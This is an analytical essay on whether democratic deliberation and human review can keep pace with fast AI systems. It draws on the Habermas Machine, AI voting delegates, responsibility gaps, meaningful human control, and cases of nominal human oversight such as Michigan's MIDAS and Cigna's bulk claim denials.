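Deliberation can lose influence when events move faster, even if people deliberate as well as they ever did. Political theorists worried about this long before the current generation of AI. William Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) traces the problem to the separation of powers. In the traditional view, legislatures deliberate slowly and make general rules for the future, courts judge past events, and the executive deals quickly with the present. In a faster society, statutes go out of date sooner and more situations seem to need an immediate response, so legislatures hand discretion to the executive. A parliament may therefore decide less and less, even if it debates as carefully as before.

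The sociologist Hartmut Rosa gives a broader account in *Social Acceleration* (English translation, 2013). He distinguishes faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of life, and thinks each drives the others. He argues that democratic politics can't keep up because people need time to form a common will, and more time when they share fewer assumptions. Governments then mostly react to economic and technical changes they once hoped to direct. Both accounts are interpretations of modern history, which makes them hard to test. A defender of fast executive action could also accept Scheuerman's description without sharing his concern.

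MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI capable of doing research would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. The acceleration would be uneven, because people's thinking, learning and conversation are hard to speed up and many institutions have rigid schedules. If every process sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. To illustrate the uneven case, they imagine that the century from 1925 to 2025 brought all the same inventions on the same dates, but that everybody was awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have had about a tenth of the time to understand nuclear weapons before deciding what to do with them.

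They also imagine the same century running at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a quite different and much riskier course. This is speculation, but few people were better placed to judge what the extra days of discussion changed.

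The tenfold figure is a forecast and may be too high or too low, but the mechanism works at any speed. If the world changes ten times as fast, a citizens' assembly that takes a year to report will deliver advice about a world that has since gone through ten years' worth of change at today's pace. Even if its members deliberated well, the delay described in the previous section gives people a serious reason to look for something faster.

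### From mediators to delegates

One approach is to speed up the parts of deliberation that the participants don't do themselves. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a study with 5,734 participants. They had built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to do the work of a human mediator. Members of a small group each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election to choose which drafts the members saw. The members then ranked those drafts themselves, criticised the winner and voted again on revised versions.

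*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that the machine wrote in seconds what took human mediators several minutes. A round on one question still took about 15 minutes, much of which the participants must have spent reading and writing. The researchers also report that groups ended up less divided than they began, even though the process was much shorter than a weekend.

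Critics have since questioned what the Habermas Machine speeds up. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an objection by Volpe (2025) that a system built to maximise agreement may work against deliberation, since Habermas did not think people should steer their discussions towards consensus. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among positions people have already stated from AI that writes the agreement for them. They think the second kind risks replacing deliberation. Groups using the Habermas Machine had the final say, though, because their members could reject or criticise what the model wrote.

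A model that can predict how someone would rank a statement could also cast that person's vote, without waiting for them. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that reads each bill and votes according to its owner's preferences. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes work that supplies some of the theory for such agents. Jarrett and colleagues (2025) defined a faithful digital representative as one that brings about the same collective outcome as the person it represents would have. Fish and colleagues (2025), writing on "generative social choice", offered guarantees that a small set of statements will proportionally represent a population's free-form opinions.

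*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that democratic feedback and regulation, which take years or decades, are too slow for systems that change rapidly. It therefore proposes that AI systems work from a richer model of what people value, including why they value it and how reflection might change it. Such a system could settle new cases quickly in ways that people could trace back to values they had already endorsed.

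A strong objection to the premise that deliberation takes human time is that a machine might predict the outcome much faster. A crude AI delegate votes as its owner would vote today, so it misses whatever she would have learned from discussion. A better one would vote as she would have voted after a weekend of good discussion. If it can predict that vote correctly in a millisecond, it is unclear why she would need the weekend.

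Low and colleagues have tried out a much cruder kind of delegate on Habermolt, a public website. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and then joins deliberations in her absence. There it writes an opinion for her, ranks candidate group statements, and may propose its own. Users can correct anything the agent does, and a weekly e-mail shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled each other more than those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes alone opened with the same phrase. The low rate of revision might mean that users were satisfied, but the similarity of the opinions suggests that they partly reflected the language model's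 own habits.

### Predicting a decision and authorising it

Better models may fix these faults, so the objection needs an answer that doesn't depend on the faults. The usual reply is that predicting a decision is not the same as authorising it. A surgeon may know that a patient would agree to an operation, but if the patient is awake, the surgeon still has to ask. Her "yes" serves mainly to give him permission, which only she can give, rather than to tell him what she wants. Enríquez and colleagues make a related point about groups. They say an AI system that produces consensus without human deliberation may achieve agreement, but not the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and creates the conditions for it to be binding.

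Medicine also offers a counterexample, because a prediction can stand in for consent when nobody can ask the patient. If she is unconscious, doctors often ask a relative what she would have wanted and act on the answer. Someone who favours AI delegates could argue that machine speed creates the same situation, since no one can consult a citizen about a decision due in 40 milliseconds. The comparison is fair for real emergencies. In other cases, somebody chose to run the system at that speed, so they cannot rely on predicted consent, just as a surgeon who sedated a patient to avoid asking her could not.

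A second reply is that democracies already let some people decide for others. Most citizens have never read the laws that bind them, and a member of parliament who votes on 200 bills a year hasn't asked her constituents about most of them. If her votes can bind her constituents, it seems arbitrary to say that a more accurate delegate's votes can't.

But a representative has her authority because people elected her under rules they could contest, and because they can remove her. It doesn't depend on how accurately she predicts their views. Plenty of legislators predict their constituents' views badly and still hold office legitimately, and a pollster who predicts them perfectly has no right to vote in parliament. The rejoinder therefore works against the view that citizens must take every decision themselves, and it leaves room for AI delegates that people have really appointed and can really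 dismiss. But it doesn't show that predicting people's views accurately gives a delegate the authority to act for them.

That makes appointment and dismissal the weak points. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments by Mooers and colleagues (2024) in which voters could delegate their votes to other people. Delegation did worse than having everyone vote and worse than letting unsure voters abstain, and participants struggled to judge how good a potential delegate was. An AI delegate that votes on everything would be harder to judge. If its owner has to check each vote, she has the same problem as the reviewer, too many decisions to check, and if she never checks, her power to dismiss it does little.

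### A fast assembly and a perfect prediction

Two thought experiments help to separate time from authorship. In the first, engineers find a way to run human minds a thousand times faster, and the voters from Dallas repeat their weekend at that speed. The meeting, which originally ran from Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime, now takes about four minutes on an ordinary clock. The voters still listen, misunderstand each other, object and change their minds, in the same order and with the same experience of time passing. This assembly seems to lack nothing that deliberation requires, so the number of hours on the clock can't be essential. Deliberation requires people to go through certain steps, and human biology determines how long those steps take.

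The fast assembly could deliberate internally without ordinary human time, but it would have trouble dealing with people outside it. A 90-minute session with an expert who lives at ordinary speed would seem to the members to last two months. In one ordinary day in session, they would live through almost three years, longer than a term in the US House of Representatives, while their voters would have only that day to hear from them and object. The members might reason superbly and still come to speak only for themselves, because representing people who live in ordinary time requires ordinary time.

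In the second thought experiment, people think at their usual speed, and a model predicts in one second, without error, what an assembly of them would decide after full deliberation. Actual models are far from that accurate. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a 2017 case in which a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Of the panellists who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after studying the material and 59.2% after a three-day session. For each model, the researchers used real respondents' survey answers to create 498 simulated citizens, who debated in groups of six. The debates ended with a majority for halting construction under all six models, and support for resuming ranged from 31% to 49%.

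The simulated citizens argued politely and many changed sides, but the results were much the same when Jang and colleagues prevented them from seeing each other's arguments. The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways, since each simulated citizen consisted of at most five facts and a survey answer, and the debates left out the real session's expert presentations and moderators. Still, when asked directly, every model correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming.

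Suppose the model had been perfect and had predicted in one second that 59.2% would favour resuming. A government that wanted only the panel's verdict should prefer the prediction to the expense of a three-day meeting. But no citizen would have heard an opponent's reasons, and the people on the losing side would have had no chance to put their case to anyone. Even if the model simulated the panellists so completely that the simulations really thought, and so may have deliberated, the citizens of South Korea would learn the result without having taken part. And the public could confirm that the model was perfect only by continuing to convene real panels and comparing the results.

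Nobody would have decided anything yet, either, though that could change quickly. If a legislature, after an ordinary debate, passed a law making the model's predictions binding in local planning disputes for two years, each verdict would still take one second, and nobody would deliberate about the particular dispute. But the verdict would have authority, because people with the right to decide that it should count had done so. A decision's authority therefore comes from the people who authorise it, and time matters because those people are human and can't properly authorise what they haven't had time to understand.

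This supports a narrower version of the first premise than its defenders usually give. People must deliberate and consent for themselves, and both take human time, but nothing about either function determines how often people must perform it. Under the planning law, legislators would spend their time granting and renewing the model's mandate. If the model settled 10,000 disputes before the first renewal, they could read perhaps a few dozen, and would have to decide from that sample whether they still understood what they were authorising.

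## Judgment by a person who must answer for it

If the legislators renew the planning model's mandate, they authorise the machine in general, but someone who loses a particular dispute may still want a person to have judged her case. The state exercises much of its power over people through individual judgments like this, as when a judge sets a sentence or an official finds that a claimant has cheated the benefits system. The judge and the official each have to answer for the result, which means explaining it to the people it affects and accepting blame if it was wrong. The first premise applies to such judgments only if a machine that reached the same verdicts in a millisecond would leave something out.

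*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency automated its fraud findings with a program called MIDAS. The program flagged claimants, sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes they didn't monitor, and charged them with fraud. If a claimant did not respond, it began taking money from her wages and tax refunds. No official took part. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

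The comparison seems to favour human review, but the reviewers may have handled different kinds of cases, and getting 44 of every 100 accusations wrong is still a terrible record. Accuracy is also weak support for the first premise. If a better program had been wrong only 5% of the time, error rates alone would have given no reason to bring the reviewer back.

### Nine roles for a human in the loop

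Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, complain that lawmakers often require a human in the loop without saying what the human should do. They list nine possible roles but take no position on which decisions need a person. The table's last column, which is not from their list, covers whether a faster machine could fill each role.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Could a faster machine do it? |
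|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and adapt general rules to unusual cases | Yes, if it makes fewer mistakes |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Often, if the same fault can't disable both |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | In part |
| Dignitary | Ensure that the system respects those affected as people | Disputed |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | No |
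| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | No, but the person may not need to do anything either |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes, a timer is enough |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | No, by definition |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Often |

Error correction is probably the easiest role to hand over to a machine. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions would correct the estimate. But she can do that because she has information the program lacks, and someone could supply it by adding a question about transfusions to the form.

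Friction is the only role whose sole purpose is to slow a process down. A regulator could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade, but a compulsory one-second pause would also slow it, without taking up anyone's attention. The need to slow a process down is therefore not enough to justify putting a person in it.

Justification is harder to classify. Someone who loses her benefits needs to know the reasons so that she can accept or contest the decision. Language models can now produce fluent reasons in seconds, but those may not be the reasons that led to the decision. Crootof and colleagues raise the same problem with a human who explains a machine's output without understanding it. The claimant also needs someone or something that will change the decision if she has a good answer. Much of the time this takes is spent by the claimant in opening the letter,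 finding her old payslips and writing back, and a machine can wait for that too. MIDAS failed partly because nobody made sure that claimants had a real chance to reply.

The roles also require different powers. To correct errors, a person must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, she must understand how the machine reached it, but she needn't be able to change it. If an organisation only wants someone to blame, she needs neither the understanding nor the power to change the result. Accountability and dignity seem to be the roles that most clearly need a human being, and there are three arguments for this.

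### Judges who could face judgment themselves

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a reason for human judges that doesn't depend on how well they judge. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In a democracy, the people who judge others should be liable to the same kind of judgment, so that judgment is a form of self-rule.
2. A machine is not liable to it, since it can't stand trial or suffer a sentence as a person does.
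3. Machines should therefore not make such judgments, even if they would make them better.

Their main example is the criminal jury. They think judging has a "there but for the grace of god" quality because a juror who convicts a stranger this year could be a defendant next year. They would accept robot jurors once the legal system has robot defendants.

Unemployment benefits fit the argument unusually well, because an official who reviews fraud accusations in Michigan could lose her job, claim benefits and face the same accusation. But a senior judge is unlikely ever to stand trial for burglary, so some human judges already fit the ideal poorly.

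A human reviewer working at machine speed would satisfy the argument's premise but lose most of its benefit. An official who confirms an accusation in two seconds could face one herself just as easily as an official who takes an hour. But this can affect her judgment only if she has time to think about the claimant and imagine being in the claimant's position.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is a formal ideal serving substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One such end might be protection from judges who carelessly impose burdens they will never bear. Human judges may need to share the risk to be careful, whereas a machine might be careful without sharing it. But somebody still decides how readily the machine accuses people, and that person may never need unemployment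 benefits. The objection is weaker still if the end is self-rule, because it is hard to see how citizens would be judging one another if machines did the judging.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue almost the reverse in *Rule by Automation*, that automating government decisions can make people freer and more equal. An official with discretion over a claimant's money has some power over the claimant, who may have to be polite even when the official is hostile. A machine that applies the rules without discretion would remove that power. This is a serious point, but under MIDAS no official had discretion over individual cases, and claimants were still in the power of whoever had decided what should happen when a letter went unanswered.

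In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. In a lecture summarised in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez explained why mercy is hard to automate. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved, so legal rules can't fully explain it. The summary claims only that mercy will be "far harder to automate".

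A program could shorten prison sentences at random, or whenever it predicted that a judge would have relented. The prisoner would go home early, but nobody with the right to punish him would have chosen to be lenient. He might not care about the difference. People who think it matters are making a claim about what kind of legal system to have, and a prisoner's relief at an early release doesn't settle that.

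### Harm that nobody controlled

The second argument concerns responsibility after something goes wrong. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people can justly hold someone responsible only for what she could control, which means she must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives. Matthias argues that nobody meets this condition when a machine learns as it operates. The manufacturer can't predict what the machine will do once it has learned from its surroundings, and the operator often can't supervise it. When such a machine causes harm, there may be no one people can justly blame. Society must then either give up these machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

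In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth drives a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes each way, so her command to stop arrives at least 40 minutes after a hole comes into view. If the vehicle falls into the hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames her. Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself, using its own record of which kinds of ground were easy to cross. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician has given no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the mistake came from what the vehicle had learned on Mars.

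In Matthias's account, speed is only one obstacle to supervision. He says nobody can control a system of 16 lifts in a 90-floor building in real time, because it works too fast and has too many variables. A machine may also have better information than its operator, and even a slow machine that learns can do things nobody foresaw. Slowing a machine down therefore doesn't close the responsibility gap, though it may give someone a chance to gain the control that responsibility requires.

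Matthias also considers having a human expert check a machine's cancer diagnoses and take responsibility for them. He rejects this "trivial solution" because the machine is meant for places that have no expert, and because nobody would need the machine if every one could have an expert. He seems to overlook that a specialist in a distant city might check only the tenth of cases that the machine flagged as doubtful, and the machine would still save her most of the work.

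Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses the gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He finds no satisfactory candidate when an autonomous weapon kills, so he concludes that deploying one is unethical. Outside war, people often accept harm for which nobody is to blame. Matthias points out that society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. That may be enough for the executive in another of his examples, who misses a meeting because a learning lift keeps him waiting for half an hour. It is less satisfactory when the state charges a claimant with fraud. The state can refund her money, but she can also reasonably expect someone to explain why it accused her of dishonesty.

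In Michigan, however, the gap was much smaller than one might expect from an automated system. Since 93% of the accusations were wrong, an official who checked 20 of them before the agency took anyone's wages could have expected to find 18 or 19 mistakes. At an hour per case, the check would have taken half a week. The people running the program couldn't have kept up with every accusation, but they could have learned the relevant facts and acted differently, so they had the kind of control that Matthias requires.

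Someone might reply that this makes them responsible for running a bad system, not for any particular false accusation. Matthias draws a similar line when he says that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, which is different from being responsible for the executive's missed meeting. The distinction hardly matters for a claimant in Michigan, because almost everyone the program accused had the same complaint. It matters more for a well-tested program that makes one mistake in a thousand, because its operators might have done nothing wrong even though an innocent person would face a charge.

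People also make blameless mistakes, for example when a judge believes an honest witness who has misremembered. The judge can still say what she believed and why, and reconsider it when the witness corrects himself. When a machine makes a mistake, there may be nobody who can do this. The lack of an explanation may therefore be harder to accept than any other part of the responsibility gap, including the lack of someone to blame.

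### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is control in which a system responds to the relevant human reasons and a person can rightly answer for what it does. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven analysed it as two conditions, tracking and tracing, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply to AI agents. As an argument about machine decisions, it runs as follows:

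1. A system should make decisions that someone must answer for only if it is under meaningful human control.
2. That control requires tracking, which means that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
3. It also requires tracing, which means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands its capabilities and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.
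4. A system that fails either condition should therefore not make such decisions.

A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Automatic brakes track a driver's reason to avoid hitting pedestrians if they engage when someone steps into the road and would not have engaged otherwise. They do this better than the driver can because they are faster. So tracking requires human reasons, but the system can act quickly, and no person has to act at the moment of decision.

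Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio refined the condition by asking how close a reason is to the action. A proximal reason bears directly on what to do now, such as slowing down for a bend. A distal reason is broader and more remote, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car could respond perfectly to every bend and pedestrian and still fail to follow the plan for the journey. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It may have a good proximal reason to answer a journalist promptly, but it must also respect her commitment to keep unpublished work confidential.

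MIDAS fails the tracking test badly if the relevant reason is to recover money from people who cheated. The test is whether the program would have treated a claimant it accused differently if the only change were whether she had committed fraud. For most of the people it accused, innocence evidently made no difference. The program may still have responded exactly as designed to each proximal fact, such as a suspicious record or a missing reply.

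The result depends on whose reasons count, and Baum and colleagues note that the original framework leaves this open. If the relevant people were officials who wanted to collect as much money as possible and did not care whom they took it from, MIDAS might have tracked their reasons quite well. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even when the people subject to its decisions have completely lost control. The argument protects the claimant only if it adds the premise that her reasons, or the public's reasons for having a benefits system, are among those that count.

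Tracing requires a person, because only a person can understand a system and bear moral responsibility for it. Understanding takes time, but a person can acquire it before the system runs. An engineer might spend three months learning how a benefits program works before it decides a million cases. If the agency replaces the program every month, she will never catch up, however slowly it handles each case. Tracing therefore depends on how often the system changes compared with how fast someone can understand the changes.

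Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. An official who approves accusations without understanding them meets neither condition, while an engineer who never sees an individual case might meet the second. Baum and colleagues also argue that someone who sets a system's instructions in advance can have a duty to answer for its actions even when she is not at fault. A later section examines this argument.

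### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some European writers treat human involvement in a decision as a fundamental right, and Crootof and colleagues report that France bans automated decision-making in the courts. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the appeal to dignity. In the stronger version, a machine that makes an important decision about someone treats that person as an object, so the mere presence of a human judge shows respect. In the weaker version, the human matters because of what she does, such as considering individual circumstances or hearing a challenge. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom they quote, calls the stark view that automation is an affront to dignity "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic".

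Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, doubts that there is a general right of this kind. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible justifications (accuracy, people's interest in participating and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and effects on wider society) and rejects them all. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which roughly means that the state must test its machines and correct them for error and unfairness. Such a right would have helped the people MIDAS accused at least as much as a right to human review, since the reviewers' accusations were wrong 44% of the time.

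But a well-calibrated machine still makes mistakes. If a program accuses 10,000 people of fraud and is right about 99% of them, it wrongly accuses 100 people while still meeting Huq's standard. Each of them needs a way to show that the machine was wrong, which a right of appeal to a person would provide. If one in twenty of those accused appealed, officials would hear 500 cases instead of 10,000. This narrower right seems easier to defend than a right to a human decision in every case. It would work only if people received the accusation and had time to answer it, and MIDAS's claimants often did not.

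A defender of the broader right could point to a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, cited by Crootof and colleagues, in which people found legal decisions less legitimate as AI played a larger part in them. However, it mattered far more to them whether someone had collected the data specifically for the decision or a third party had assembled it. People's sense of legitimacy could also change as they get used to machines. The study is some evidence that human involvement reassures people, and an organisation can exploit that reassurance. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) warn that when a human only appears to have a say, the people affected lose a meaningful chance to contest the decision.

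Human judges are harder to defend if machines are more accurate. Suppose that judges wrongly jail 30 of every 1,000 defendants and a program would wrongly jail 20. Keeping the judges would then mean wrongly jailing ten more people. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson openly accept that kind of harm, since they think people should keep certain judgments even if machines become demonstrably better at them. Crootof and colleagues are more tentative. They doubt that sentencing algorithms will predict reoffending better than judges do, but say that even if the algorithms did, the value of dignity and justification might favour keeping a judge central to sentencing.

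The conflict is less severe if the human can only make the decision more lenient. A program might set the maximum sentence, and a judge might reduce it out of mercy after hearing from the defendant. Sentences would be less consistent, because two people who committed the same crime could serve different terms. If judges found it easier to imagine themselves in the position of defendants who resembled them, role-reversibility itself would make the results less fair.

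### Blame without control

A more cynical reason for keeping a human in the loop is to have someone to blame. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

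Crootof and colleagues describe a collision involving the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer, in August 2017. The ship's new navigation system had proved unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. A display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

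The captain was the human in the loop, and the authorities held him accountable. But he lacked important information about the system, so it is doubtful that he could fairly answer for everything that followed. If accountability only requires a named person who can take the blame, an organisation can meet that requirement by hiring someone for the purpose. It might even prefer to give that person little power, because they would then be less likely to interfere.

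A defender can reply that this is a misuse of accountability. Crootof and colleagues say that a human might legitimately bear responsibility if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time to make the final decision". Matthias's principle leads to the same conclusion, since someone who couldn't have known the facts or chosen differently wasn't in control. Slowness matters here because a person can fairly answer for a particular verdict only if she had time to understand and reject it, however fast the machine reached it. She may be able to answer for the system as a whole because of earlier work, such as the check of 20 cases that Michigan's officials could have done.

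The Michigan settlement requires a person to take part in every finding of fraud. The agency can fairly ask her to answer for the finding if she has an hour with the file, can telephone the claimant and can drop the charge. But if she has only 14 seconds, like the two reviewers with 4,000 requests, the agency is making her responsible for an accusation she had no real opportunity to judge.

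## Telling real human involvement from nominal involvement

An agency that gives its officials 14 seconds to review each case can still truthfully say that a person approves every accusation before it goes out. But the second premise in the defence of human roles is that people shape outcomes for reasons of their own, and a person's approval can be required for a decision without that person shaping it. In many countries, for example, a notary must sign every house sale but has no say in the price.

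A reviewer shapes an outcome only if she judges the case on its merits and her judgment affects the outcome. If either condition fails, her signature still appears under the machine's proposal, just as it would if both were met, so an outsider can't easily tell which condition failed, or whether either did.

### Apparent and actual involvement

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish whether a person is in the loop from whether a person appears to be. They count someone as in the loop only if she has some meaningful influence over particular cases after a machine has sorted them, which is a stricter test than whether she acts as a gate. Combining the two questions gives four possibilities.

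| | A person influences the decision | No person influences it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to** | A doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of a scan (manifest humanity) | A clerk announces a refusal she can't change (skeuomorphic humanity) |
| **No person appears to** | Hidden workers steer a "self-driving" delivery robot (faux automation) | A machine draws lottery numbers (full automation) |

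A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older version of something, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. The clerk in the table works at a motor vehicle office that accepts only paper insurance cards. A driver who has his card on his phone may plead with her, because people can usually make exceptions, but she has no authority to make one. He wastes his effort and may not realise that he needs to complain to someone else.

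In faux automation, people make the opposite mistake and blame the software for what a person did. Google's telephone assistant Duplex involved both kinds of confusion. It sounded human to the businesses it called, but Google admitted that human callers started about a quarter of the calls and that people stepped in during about 15% of the rest.

Having a person deliver an automated decision isn't always deceptive. Many patients would rather hear a grave prognosis from a doctor, even if a program made the prediction. But a person's visible presence is poor evidence that they helped make the decision, and so is a delay. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that some designers deliberately slow their software down because users distrust instant answers. An applicant who waits three days for a decision therefore can't infer that anyone spent time on it.

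### Monitoring, a final choice and repeated interaction

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) assess human involvement by what the machine does with a person's answers. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is a program that stops at certain points, sends a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continues with whatever answer it gets. Here the oracle is a person, who may be tired, biased or wrong.

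Chiodo and colleagues' central concept is the "real query", a question whose answers lead to different sets of possible results. If a benefits program asks an official six questions but would reach the same result whatever she answered, it has made no real queries. Stopping the program doesn't count as a result. They then distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a program that plans a car journey.

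- In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries, and the person can only let it continue or stop it. The planner offers the driver one route to accept or reject.
- In an *endpoint action*, the program makes one real query at the very end and returns the answer as its result. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- In an *involved interaction*, the program makes more than one real query, possibly without any limit fixed in advance. The driver and the planner work out the destination, the departure time and the stops together, and each answer affects what the planner does next.

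Mathematically, a program under trivial monitoring computes a function that doesn't depend on the person. An endpoint action is a "many-one reduction", which turns the problem into a single question for the person. An involved interaction is a "Turing reduction", in which the program can keep querying the person and calculating until it has solved the problem.

The scheme puts most approval steps in its lowest category, "trivial", because the person can only approve or refuse. That seems right for the driver, who still needs a route after rejecting the one on offer. It seems wrong for an official who must sign before the state can end someone's benefits, because the payments continue if she refuses. Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to stop a machine can be crucial for safety, but "trivial" is a misleading name for that power when stopping the machine decides the outcome.

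They recommend involved interaction where possible, because the questions help people see something of what the machine is doing and let them contribute what they know. They also acknowledge that involved interaction makes responsibility harder to trace, and that many small exchanges can look like involvement while changing very little. It takes time too. If the official with 14 seconds has to answer six questions about each case, she has just over two seconds for each question.

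### Control over the agenda

Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,048,576 different routes. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a planner could in theory skip the questions and let the driver choose from the full list. No driver could read that many, so somebody or something has to shorten the list first. If the planner finds 50 acceptable routes and displays three, it has rejected 47 before the driver chooses.

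Who sets the options can matter even when the reviewer judges carefully. Suppose a social worker thinks a disabled client needs 20 hours of help a week. A program proposes a number that she can only approve or refuse. If she refuses, the client gets no help until the next assessment. She will approve eight hours, because eight is better than none. If she considers too much help as bad as too little, she will also approve 35, which is closer to 20 than zero is. She will therefore approve any figure between 0 and 40. If she could enter her own figure, the client would get 20 hours.

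In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed the power of officials who put a spending proposal to voters on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The worse the consequences of refusal, the more freedom the proposer has. A reviewer therefore has a real choice only if there is a tolerable alternative to the machine's proposal, or if the reviewer has the power to write one.

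The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, describes a less visible form of agenda control in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It notes that a program that only makes recommendations has already determined which data matter and what to infer from them. The person who receives the recommendation may never learn what the program left out.

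### Cigna's bulk denials

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a health claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that for some of these reviews, Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, used a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check whether it covered the treatment for the patient's condition. Claims that failed the check went to a Cigna doctor, who signed denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not look at patients' records, and one said that 50 denials took only 10 seconds.

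Company documents showed that doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas five-minute reviews would have taken about 25,000 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a fuller reply, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence. Cigna said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after patients had received them, so nobody went without care. It also said that the system paid the vast majority of claims automatically, and that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of all its claims.

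These points bear on how much harm the system did, but the reply doesn't dispute the 1.2 seconds. It also suggests a better defence, which is that a doctor may have nothing to add if the rule is sound and the codes really don't match. But then the people who wrote the list made the decision. In 2014, Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after its officials estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Those officials had time to weigh the consequences, and they probably settled more claims in one decision than a careful doctor could review in a year.

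The list could also be wrong about a particular patient. Cigna refused to pay $350 for one man's vitamin D test because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test revealed one. He appealed twice, and seven months after the test an outside doctor found it had been necessary. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal PxDx denials, so it would have learned of few such mistakes through appeals.

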